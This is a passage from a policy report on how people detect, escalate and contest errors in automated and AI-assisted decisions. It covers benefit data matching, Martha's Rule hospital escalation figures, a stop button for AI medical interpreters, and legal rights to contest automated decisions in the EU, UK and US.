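An agency can find many false matches by fully investigating a random sample before acting on the rest. If Centrelink had obtained fortnightly payslips for a few hundred averaged debts, it would have learned how many were false. HMRC's pilot did something similar, but its results no longer applied once HMRC dropped the payroll check. A pilot tests one process, so an agency that changes the process needs to test it again.

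Agencies can also keep paying claimants while checking their eligibility. HMRC has done this since March 2026, giving claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. Four more weeks of Child Benefit for one child comes to about £108, so paying it to all 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost roughly £1 million, or somewhat more because some have several children. HMRC estimates that the enquiries saved £60 million.

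The new process still finds ineligible claimants, who made up almost half of the first 650 or so cases. That share may rise, because in the earlier round eligible people's cases tended to close first. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, said in its *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC was right to look for new ways to tackle fraud and error.

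Rulings against an agency are another source of evidence if somebody reads them together. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal publish them so that an agency could not repeatedly lose the same argument in private. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

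None of this would necessarily have caught the missing discretion in the Targeted Compliance Framework. A sample of cancelled payments would have looked correct to anyone who believed the law still required cancellation, so someone had to compare the software with the new statute. The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to test a system against the legislation whenever they modify the system. Here the law changed but the system did not, so a test tied only to software updates would have come too late. Agencies also need to test the system whenever the law changes.

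### Medicaid's new work requirement

American states are about to begin data matching on a very large scale. By 1 January 2027, 43 states and the District of Columbia must require many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. People can also qualify by earning $580 a month, the federal minimum wage for 80 hours. Parents of young children, medically frail people and several other groups are exempt.

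States must check whether each person complies when they apply for coverage and when they renew it. If a state cannot verify compliance, it must send the person a notice and give them 30 days to prove that they comply or are exempt, according to CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026). Anyone who does not can lose their coverage but may reapply at any time.

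States must warn people before ending their coverage, whereas HMRC at first stopped payments without warning. But people missing from the data still have to prove that they meet the requirement. A cleaner who works 25 hours a week for cash meets it, but no payroll record will show this. The timing of earnings could also cause errors. If a state used quarterly wage records, as Michigan did, a man who earned $600 in the month that counted and nothing in the other two would average $200 a month. He would then appear not to have met the requirement.

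Medical frailty is even harder to verify. KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* explains that a diagnosis alone is not enough, because the state must also consider whether the condition limits the person's ability to work. States may use algorithms that score people's health from their insurance claims. Someone too ill or too poor to see a doctor regularly will have few claims and could score as healthy.

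A federal court eased the burden of proof for medical frailty in October 2026, after several states sued, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law Medicaid Work Requirements*. In November, CMS told states about an optional "hold harmless" period for introducing the work requirement. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says states need to build automatic checks, auditable lists of diagnosis codes, notices, appeals procedures and data exchanges with health plans, and notes that the federal rule came out only seven months before the deadline.

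Supporters of the requirement want to promote work and self-sufficiency, but whether it will do so is separate from whether states can tell who is working. KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026) notes that most adults on Medicaid already work or face barriers to working. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026) reports that confusion and paperwork in earlier state programmes caused significant losses of coverage.

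States will have to send CMS data on how the requirement is working. A count of people removed will not show how many of them worked but could not prove it. A state could find out by phoning a random sample of the people it removed and, with their permission, asking their employers.

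## Escalation while the service is under way

Escalation means passing a doubtful case, while the service is still under way, to someone who can judge it and act. By contrast, a state that phones people it has removed from Medicaid finds its mistakes after those people have lost their coverage.

Escalation reduces verification asymmetry by giving the person who has detected the error some authority, usually only the power to start a review. A mother who thinks her son's infection is getting worse can't prescribe a different antibiotic, but if she can summon a doctor, what she has noticed may still change his treatment.

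### What a working route needs

Suppose the son's hospital has a telephone line for worried relatives. It will help his mother only if it meets four requirements:

1. She knows that the line exists.
2. She can use it without permission from the doctor she doubts, or from the system whose output she doubts.
3. Whoever answers can judge the problem and either act or bring in someone who can.
4. The answer comes before the harm is done.

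A hospital can truthfully say that it has a helpline while failing any of these. Staff may mention the line only on admission day, when patients and families struggle to absorb information, as the research review *Patient and family activated escalation systems* points out. If the mother has to ask a nurse to place the call, a nurse who agrees with the doctor may talk her out of it. The person who answers may be a receptionist who takes a message, or a second doctor who reads the same notes and repeats the first doctor's conclusion. Speed matters more in some services than in others. A child with sepsis may have only hours, whereas Australia's planned review route for exceptional aged care cases could take weeks and still correct someone's funding.

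A language barrier can prevent all four requirements from being met. If the mother speaks only Amharic, she cannot read a poster in English. She needs someone to interpret before she can ask for the number, and the person who answers may not understand her. If the hospital is using an AI interpreter and she thinks it is making mistakes, she has to complain through that same interpreter.

### Martha's Rule

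Martha's Rule lets patients in English hospitals, and their families, call for an urgent review by a different clinical team. It is the largest current test of patient-triggered review, though it does not involve AI. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family repeatedly warned hospital staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

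Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff must ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Staff who think colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can call for a review, and patients and families can do the same through a number the hospital advertises. The standard NHS contract requires all three parts across England's acute hospitals by 31 March 2027 (Blackwood, 2026, *Martha's Rule and the perioperative team*).

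A family that calls doesn't have to prove anything or suggest a diagnosis, according to *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a guide by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. The reviewer should be independent of the team treating the patient and explain the outcome to the caller. The family cannot insist on a particular test or treatment.

As designed, this meets the second and third requirements well, but it meets the first less reliably. The NIHR Policy Research Unit's *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026) describes an early evaluation at three NHS trusts. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper, the evaluation found that patients, families and staff felt the scheme gave them more of a voice, but that hospitals needed to make more people aware of it and better inform callers of what had happened after a call. *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule*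 notes that someone who is getting sicker may also have trouble remembering how to call. Relatives can call instead if they are there. None of the calls about deteriorating patients aged 18 or under came from the patient.

### What happened after the calls

The latest NHS England figures, which Penningtons Manches Cooper summarizes, cover September 2024 to July 2026. Hospitals received 19,177 calls, 72 percent of them from families and carers. The reviewers judged that 5,660 calls (30 percent) concerned acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's health. Of those, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment. Together, these changes followed 18 percent of all calls and 61 percent of the calls about deterioration.

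NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) describes the transfers as potentially life-saving, which is true of some of them. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the 574 transfers up to that month. Hospitals recorded 200 as moves to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, and 203 as referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward. The other changes in treatment ranged from surgery to a blood test.

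We cannot tell from any of these figures how many patients the scheme saved, because there is no comparison group. Suppose 100 patients go to intensive care after a call. Without the calls, the ward staff might have moved 90 of them an hour later, or only 10, and the published tables would be the same in either case.

NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, a three-year study under way at England's public funder of health research, will look at deaths and intensive care admissions. Almost every acute hospital now has Martha's Rule, so the researchers can't simply compare hospitals with and without it. They can examine trends before and after it began, and the 143 pilot sites started well before the rest. But those sites chose to take part and may already have been better at responding to deteriorating patients.

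The most useful evidence so far is about what the hospitals' own measurements missed. Nurses regularly record a patient's heart rate, temperature and other vital signs and combine them into an early warning score, which triggers a review if it is high enough. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases (81 percent), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

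Here the record looked reassuring while someone at the bedside could see a problem, which is the pattern in verification asymmetry. The numbers still call for some caution, because a low score doesn't mean the ward staff had noticed nothing, and a reviewer facing an anxious family may order a test partly to reassure everyone. NHS England itself warns against using the data to compare methods of detecting deterioration.

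In the other 439 cases, the score was already high enough to trigger a review, but someone still felt the need to call. These hospitals had the information but apparently had not acted on it fast enough, in the caller's opinion. *Getting rights right*, an ethical critique written when the government first adopted the rule, argues that a right to a second opinion does not by itself fix an unwillingness to listen. The rule does give families a way round a doctor who won't listen, but they have to realize they need one.

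### Are people calling too often?

Merope Mills, Martha's mother, said in March 2026 that the process "is not being overused." An anonymous nurse who answers the calls at one hospital trust is less sure in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026). The trust had run a similar service for six years and typically received five to ten calls a month. As more people heard of Martha's Rule, the nurse says, more of them called about complaints and waiting times.

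The national figures partly support the nurse. Subtracting each published total from the next gives the monthly averages below. They are approximate because hospitals sometimes correct their earlier returns.

| Period | Calls a month | Calls about deterioration a month | Share about deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 632 | 216 | 34% |
| January to March 2026 | 1,121 | 293 | 26% |
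| April to July 2026 | 1,424 | 331 | 23% |

The share of calls about deterioration has fallen by about a third, but their number has kept rising. Between the last two periods, hospitals took about 300 more calls a month and found about 38 more cases of deterioration. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how long the other calls take and how serious the 38 cases are.

A call that isn't about deterioration can still be worth making. Up to March 2026, reviewers classed 37 percent of these calls as clinical concerns, such as a delayed scan or a problem with medicines, 37 percent as communication problems, and only 11 percent as non-clinical. A patient who has missed a dose of an important medicine has good reason to call, even if a critical care nurse isn't the ideal person to answer.

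The volume is also still small. The highest monthly total was 1,678 calls, in July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). Across 221 hospital sites, that averages fewer than eight calls each, about what the nurse's trust used to receive. A few hospitals may receive far more, and the nurse may work at one of them.

Making the number harder to find would reduce calls but, as with complaints, might deter people with good reasons to call as much as anyone else. The nurse proposes clearer expectations and suitable routes for other concerns. Someone angry about a four-hour wait could then call a different number, leaving the outreach team free for patients who are getting worse.

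It is harder to say whether the scheme justifies the staff time it takes. Hospitals took 5.6 calls for every call that led to a recorded change in treatment for deterioration. If each review took a nurse an hour, each change would take less than six hours of work. That seems a small amount of work if even a few of the changes prevented a death, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many did. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven trusts needed no additional clinical staff, but it received only 69 calls. *Patient and family activated escalation systems* also suggests that the staff shortages that lead hospitals to set up such schemes may make them hard to sustain.

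### Who makes the calls

A telephone line could mainly serve people who are used to arguing with professionals. In the OpenNotes survey, patients with less education were less likely to report a serious mistake in their notes, and the same could happen with a telephone line.

So far, however, the calls about deterioration have disproportionately concerned patients from poorer areas. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8 percent of these calls, compared with 21.3 percent of hospital care episodes. Those from the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5 percent of the calls and 18.2 percent of the episodes. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect where the pilot hospitals were or how ill their patients were. Staff also made more than a quarter of these calls, so the figures don't show that poorer families are equally willing to call.

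The evidence on ethnicity and language is less reassuring. White patients were slightly overrepresented in these calls. Patients outside the White, Asian, Black and mixed categories accounted for 2.0 percent of calls but 2.9 percent of hospital episodes. Of the 2,386 calls, 84 (3.5 percent) concerned patients whose recorded language was not English. NHS England has no matching figure for all inpatients, so we can't tell whether that share is lower than expected, or by how much.

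The daily question may do more for quiet patients than the telephone line, because a nurse asks it and nobody has to decide to complain. One version, the Patient Wellness Scale, has five answers, from "much worse" to "much better". *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* describes a test with 103 patients. When patients said they felt worse, their wellness ratings tracked their early warning scores over the next day.

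The question prompted 448 calls about deterioration between June 2025 and March 2026, and 80 percent of those led to a transfer or another change in treatment. When hospitals had asked the question but something else prompted the call, the figure was 71 percent. The scale also suits patients who don't speak English, since a professional can translate the five fixed answers once and the hospital can print them on a card. A patient can then point to "much worse" without needing a live interpreter.

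### Stopping an AI interpreter

The SAFE AI Task Force, a group that promotes fair and ethical use of AI in interpreting, published guidance in 2024 and a toolkit for evaluating AI interpreting in 2025. The safeguards they cover include opt-in, risk scoring and human backup. Opt-in means that people agree to an AI interpreter before anyone uses it. Risk scoring rates a conversation by how likely an error is and how much harm it could do, so that humans interpret the riskier ones. Human backup means that a human interpreter can take over from the AI.

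Patients who are asked to opt in learn that a machine is interpreting, which they need to know before they can think of asking for a person instead. But they agree before they have heard any translation, so they also need to be able to change their minds. The consent request must also be translated reliably. If the AI interpreter translates it, patients are relying on the software to explain its own risks.

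Risk scoring leaves the decision with the institution and happens mostly before the conversation, so it will miss a patient who mentions chest pressure at a routine appointment. Human backup provides an interpreter who can judge the translation, but the patient needs a way to call for the interpreter too. The software won't do it when it assigns high confidence to a wrong translation, and the doctor won't do it when a mistranslation sounds fine in English.

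As a hypothetical example, a woman who speaks only Burmese sees a doctor about her blood pressure. In Feinberg's test, Google Translate made the most serious errors in Burmese.

1. **Before the appointment.** The receptionist plays a recording in Burmese, which a professional translator prepared. It explains that the clinic can use an AI interpreter now or a human one in 40 minutes, and that she can stop the AI at any time by pressing a red button. She chooses the AI.
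2. **The error.** The doctor asks how often she uses her inhaler. The app asks her, in Burmese, how often she uses her insulin. She has never used insulin.
3. **The stop.** She presses the button. The app goes silent and the doctor's screen shows that the patient has asked for a person. The transcript on the screen correctly says "inhaler," so without the button the doctor would have had no reason to stop.
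4. **The handover.** The button also calls a telephone interpreting service, which gives the request priority because a conversation has broken down. An interpreter joins after four minutes, and the patient explains what she heard.
5. **The check.** The interpreter asks her to repeat everything the doctor has told her so far. She says she should take her new tablets until she feels better. The doctor had told her to keep taking them even if she feels well.

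The patient missed the second error because the instruction sounded sensible. Stopping helped her mostly because it brought in someone who could check the rest of the conversation. An interpreter who corrected only the question about insulin would have left the second, more dangerous error in place.

The clinic should also save both versions of the two sentences and record that the patient stopped the session. Otherwise its log will show one completed AI conversation and one telephone call, and the vendor will not learn that the AI can change "inhaler" to "insulin."

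This arrangement depends on someone being available to take over. If no Burmese interpreter answers, the button can only pause the conversation. The doctor can postpone a routine appointment, but in an emergency may have to continue with the app, asking short questions and having the patient repeat the answers. If a hospital relies on AI for rare languages because it has no interpreters for them, its backup will be weakest where errors are most likely.

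A clinic could let patients stop many AI conversations unnecessarily and still spend much less than it would on human interpreters throughout, which weakens the cost objection to escalation. At the prices that Singh and colleagues estimate, 1,000 ten-minute conversations would cost about $30 to $40 with AI alone and $6,900 to $10,600 with interpreters by telephone or video. If patients stopped 100 of the AI conversations and each needed ten minutes with an interpreter, the total would be roughly $720 to $1,100, excluding the doctor's extra time and any fee for keeping interpreters on call.

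Some patients will press the button because they dislike the synthetic voice or prefer a person. In the United States this is hardly misuse, because health providers already have a duty to offer a qualified interpreter. Frequent stops in one language would give a clinic a reason to test the software in that language, even if patients were wrong about some of the errors.

Too few stops are probably a greater danger than too many. A patient may not want to embarrass the doctor or hold up the queue, and may assume that a sentence sounded strange because they misunderstood it. Families who use Martha's Rule have often watched a patient for days and can discuss their worries before they call, whereas a patient alone with a doctor and a translation app has only a few seconds to decide whether to speak up. Clinics could adapt the daily question by having the app pause every few minutes and play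 a recording in the patient's language that asks whether anything has sounded wrong or confusing. The patient could answer by pressing one of two buttons, so that asking for help would not depend on the translation or on the confidence to interrupt.

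## Appeals and the legal right to contest a decision

A patient who stops an AI interpreter can clear up a mistake before the appointment ends, but someone who has already received a refusal can only appeal, which means asking a person with authority to reconsider the decision.

A right to contest a decision is a legal right to challenge it and have somebody consider the challenge. An institution that receives a valid appeal has to respond, whereas staff in Uppsala had no duty to read the comments that patients attached to their notes. The person who appeals still cannot correct the error, but can require the institution to decide again with their evidence in front of it.

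### Five separate rights

Suppose a phone company refuses a man a contract because a credit agency's software gave him a low score. The agency's records include an unpaid €900 loan that belongs to someone else with the same name. Laws on automated decisions can give him up to five rights.

| Right | What he receives | What is still wrong if he has only this right |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter saying that software played a part in the refusal | He doesn't know why it refused him |
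| Explanation | The reason, which is the unpaid loan | The loan is still on his file, and he has no phone |
| Correction of data | The agency deletes the loan | The phone company's refusal stands |
| Human review | An employee looks at his case | The employee may have no power to change the result |
| A new decision | The company decides again | Nothing, if it uses the corrected file |

Before the man read the explanation, neither he nor the company could see the error. Now he can see it but cannot correct it, so the explanation alone has created verification asymmetry. He is better off, because he knows what to dispute, but he needs the other rights to get the phone. A review without an explanation would not help him much either. He could only insist that he pays his bills, and an employee looking at the same file would see the unpaid loan and agree with the software.

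An accurate explanation can also hide an error. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an explanation describes how a system reached a decision but doesn't establish whether the system followed the law. The Australian job seekers whose payments the software unlawfully cancelled could have been told truthfully that an official had found no reasonable excuse, without learning that the law also required someone to consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

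Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that organizations write a system's legal requirements in a form a computer can check. An appeal would then trigger a check of the decision against those requirements. The reviewer would need the original inputs, a record of relevant events and the version of the software that made the decision, since a later version might give a different answer. The method suits clear rules that depend little on outside facts, and it works only if the people writing the requirements interpret the law correctly.

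### European and British data protection law

The best-known right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person has the right to human intervention, to express a view, and to contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

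The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap, because a company can argue that the article doesn't apply if an employee signs each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made any decision, and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated.

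*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, describes the court's February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An algorithm had rated a woman who wanted a phone contract as financially unreliable, and the company that scored her cited trade secrets when she asked why. The court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

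The two rulings make it easier to find an error and to identify who must answer for it, but neither sets out how a review should work. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) report that guidance on Article 22 suggests the organization should review its own decision. They quote the law professor Margot Kaminski, who doubts that a company whose interests differ from its users' will always give them a fair process.

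Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The remaining restriction covers significant decisions that use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

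People in Britain can still ask for human intervention and contest a significant decision if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. An agency like HMRC, whose staff suspended each child benefit payment themselves, could argue that these rights don't apply. A claimant could reply that approving a faulty match is not meaningful involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act also requires organizations to have a procedure for data protection complaints. That duty was due to start on 19 June 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

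### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to appeals, but none gives a person the right to a new decision. All three mainly cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding on public benefits, credit and jobs.

- Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to put competent people with the necessary authority in charge of oversight, and in many cases to tell those affected that AI is involved.
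- Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether AI products comply.
- Article 86 lets a person who considers that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements.

Unlike an ordinary appeal, an Article 85 complaint can lead the regulator to act against a faulty system, which might protect thousands of people. But the regulator has no power to give the complainant the loan or benefit. BEUC recommends that people first request an explanation under Article 86 and then use what they learn to complain under Article 85. They would still need another law, such as the GDPR, to get the decision changed.

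Articles 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 26 and the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is therefore in force, but it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. Systems already in use by then are exempt from most of the duties unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

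A Bulgarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a customer of the phone company Yettel can demand human review of an automated decision, and whether a judge must conduct that review, according to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). Article 86 of the AI Act mentions only explanations, so it is unlikely to provide a right to review. In May, Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) reported that this case and another about Article 86 were still awaiting a ruling, and argued that neither could yet succeed under that article.

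### Federal guidance and Colorado's law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main guidance for federal agencies is M-25-21, a 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and should avoid burdening them unnecessarily.

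A senior agency official can waive this requirement if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and small pilots are exempt. The memo's definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's income averaging. The memo doesn't bind states or private insurers, and people cannot sue under it, although they may have appeal rights under other laws.

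Colorado defines review much more clearly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's earlier AI law in May, will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. If the outcome is adverse, the organization has 30 days to describe the software's role. The person can then ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision.

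The reviewer must be trained, be able to "approve, modify, or override" the decision, and consider the available primary evidence. They may not default to the software's output. Australia's aged care delegates cannot override a result in this way.

The right has large exceptions. Organizations have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Health providers and health plans covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are largely exempt except as employers, and insurers that follow a separate state law on algorithms count as complying. In *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, the digital privacy group EPIC criticizes the exemptions for covering many of the organizations most likely to use such software.

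Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving an organization 60 days to fix the problem. For the first budget year, half of which falls before the law applies, legislators provided $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit might delay the start of the new one.

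### Is a mistranslation a decision?

The next table compares these laws and asks whether they would cover an AI interpreter.

| Law | Who may contest | What a reviewer may change | Does it cover interpreting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Not specified | Generally no |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A person subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not specified | Generally no |
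| EU AI Act, Articles 85 and 86 | Anyone may complain; people affected by certain decisions may ask for an explanation | The system, through a regulator, but not the individual decision | Interpreting is not on the high-risk list |
| US memo M-25-21 | People affected by federal decisions that use high-impact AI | Not specified | Yes, if the translation is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision |
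| Colorado, from 2027 | A person with an adverse outcome that software materially influenced | The whole decision | Mostly no |

Suppose an AI interpreter turns a patient's "I'm allergic to penicillin" into "I'm not allergic to penicillin," and the doctor prescribes it. The doctor, not the software, made the decision about the patient, using human professional judgement. The patient could try to rely on the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the doctor drew strongly on the translation. But a credit score assesses a person, while a translation is only supposed to repeat what the person said.

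Colorado's law excludes tools that an individual uses solely to translate information for human review. The AI Act's preamble cites translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that need not count as high-risk. The GDPR's separate right to correct personal data might let the patient remove "no allergies" from their medical record, but the correction might come after they have taken the medicine.

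OMB's approach is better suited to interpreting because it considers how the translation is used in a decision. If an immigration officer refuses someone's application after an interview through an AI interpreter, the memo presumes that the translation is high-impact. The applicant could then challenge the refusal by pointing to a mistranslated answer. They would need to know what the officer heard, so the agency would have to keep a record of the conversation in both languages.

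Even a good right of appeal usually comes too late to help in a medical conversation. The US rules that require a human to review critical translations protect patients better, because the review should normally happen before anyone acts on the text.

### The case for a right to contest

The law professor Danielle Citron made an early case for adapting appeals to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law traditionally distinguishes between making a rule, on which the public can comment, and applying it to a person, who may be entitled to a hearing. Citron argued that software can blur this distinction. Programmers who translate a policy into code may change it by mistake, and the new rule applies to everyone without public debate. For example, Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 incorrect rules.

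Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that people could see what to challenge. Hearing officers would have to explain in detail how far they had relied on the software, because people tend to trust computers too readily. People could then use an appeal to expose errors in the rules as well as in the decision itself.

Kaminski and Jennifer Urban extended the argument beyond government in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals for regulating AI had focused on checking systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban argued that individuals also need a right to contest decisions, in keeping with a long tradition of due process. A system can be accurate on average and still be wrong about someone, and that person may be the only one who knows why. Letting people answer back also treats them with respect, which is valuable even when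 they lose.

"The Right to Contest AI" classifies ways of contesting decisions by whether the law sets precise rules or flexible standards, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also substantive rights. US credit card disputes have precise rules and substantive rights. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The company must finish within two billing cycles, and the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use is generally capped at $50. Article 22 of the GDPR grants a right to contest but leaves the procedure and the standard for success almost entirely undefined.

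Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 responses to a 2019 Australian government paper that proposed making AI decisions contestable. Respondents agreed that the aim was to protect individuals, and they generally expected the same processes as for human decisions, but they disagreed about what contestability was. Most responses came from academics and businesses, so they reveal little about what people affected by these decisions want.

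### The main objection

Critics object that a right to contest decisions puts the work on the people least able to do it, and that it fixes individual cases without fixing the system. Evidence supports both objections.

To contest a decision, a person has to notice the error, learn that they can appeal, meet a deadline and find evidence. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as barriers to going to court. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision to remove content or suspend an account. Many had received no instructions for appealing, or no answer when they appealed. Contesting a decision is harder for someone who is ill, homeless or unable to read the letter announcing it. Even patients with private Medicare plans appeal only a small share of denials.

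A lawyer's help is not always enough to contest a software error. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defender offices, which represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. They asked how the lawyers challenged forensic software, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. The lawyers struggled to find willing experts or the money to pay them, and had to persuade judges and jurors who tended to accept the software's results uncritically.

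Several participants also said that when a judge finally allowed them to examine a program closely, the prosecutors or the software company withdrew the evidence. This may help that defendant, but prosecutors can then use the program in the next trial without anyone having examined it. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, and a prosecutor may withdraw evidence for other reasons. But the Australian government's handling of its Robodebt losses at the tribunal had a similar effect.

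The objection is a convincing argument against relying on appeals alone, but it doesn't justify removing them, because losing the right to appeal does nothing to help a person who was wrongly refused. A more useful question is how much of the work of appealing the institution can take over.

### Continued payment during an appeal

Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. Similarly, Medicaid recipients who ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep their services until the decision, although the state may try to recover the cost if they lose.

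Continuing payments during an appeal makes it much easier for people to get by while they wait for a decision. Suppose an agency stops payments of $300 a month, 200 people appeal, each appeal takes three months and half succeed. If the agency stops paying during the appeals, 100 eligible people wait for a total of $90,000 they are owed. If it keeps paying, 100 ineligible people receive $90,000 that the agency may never recover. The sums are equal, but missing the rent for three months usually harms a family more than losing $900 harms an agency. Continuing payments also gives the agency a reason to decide quickly, because delay costs it money.

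The possibility of having to repay the money may deter the poorest people from asking for continued payment. Agencies could limit recovery to cases of dishonesty, at some cost to the budget. Continued payment also doesn't help first-time applicants, who have no payment to continue, and others must still appeal in time to get it. HMRC's newer practice of paying families while it checks their eligibility protects people who haven't yet realized that anything is wrong.

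### Complaints through a representative

An organization that represents many people can notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. It can also spread the cost of a lawyer or a statistician across hundreds of cases. The GDPR lets people authorize a non-profit body to complain for them, and allows EU countries to let such bodies act without anyone's instructions.

Since 27 July 2026, approved consumer organizations have also been able to bring representative actions against businesses over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. Because these actions are against businesses, they could help with a bank's credit software but probably not with a benefits agency's debt notices. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, so consumer groups have no such role there.

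Even with representation, a case can take years. The court approved Robodebt's larger class action settlement more than six years after the government stopped averaging incomes. Representatives also choose their cases, and they may be less interested in an error that affects 20 Burmese speakers than in one that affects 20,000 bank customers. Public funding for legal aid and advocacy groups would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

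### A duty to search for similar cases

When a successful appeal shows that an agency applied a wrong rule, the agency could be required to look for everyone else to whom it applied that rule. This would be the most direct answer to the second half of the objection, but none of the five laws expressly requires it.

In an invented example, a faulty rule wrongly refuses 1,000 people. One hundred appeal and 80 win, which leaves 920 wrong refusals. The agency then searches its records and finds 3,000 other refusals that used the rule, including all 920. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to check each one and costs $40 an hour, the search costs $30,000, or about $33 for each error it finds, compared with $120 for an appeal that takes three hours of staff time. The search also doesn't require any of the 920 people to notice the error or fill in a form.

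Governments have searched for affected cases on a much larger scale. After losing in court over how it assessed psychological distress in disability benefit claims, the British government announced in 2018 that it would review about 1.6 million cases and expected up to 220,000 people to gain. The fault was in the rules rather than in software, but such a search should be easier when a computer has recorded which rule it applied.

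The duty to search for similar cases would need limits. If an official misread one person's letter, there may be no similar cases to find, so a search makes sense mainly for faults in a rule, a data source or a program. Reviewers would have to record which of these caused the error, because the agency could not work out what to search for from a note saying only "decision changed".

It would also make losing an appeal more expensive. An agency that faces a search of 3,000 files might fight the first appeal much harder, or avoid the search by settling each appeal before anyone rules on the cause. The duty should therefore also cover cases that the agency settles or concedes, and someone outside the agency should decide whether the fault is likely to have affected others.

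## Independent checking

In an independent check, someone who did not produce the output tests whether it is correct, without relying on the same information or method. Such a check can find an error that nobody has noticed or complained about, whereas a search for similar cases begins only after somebody has appealed and won.

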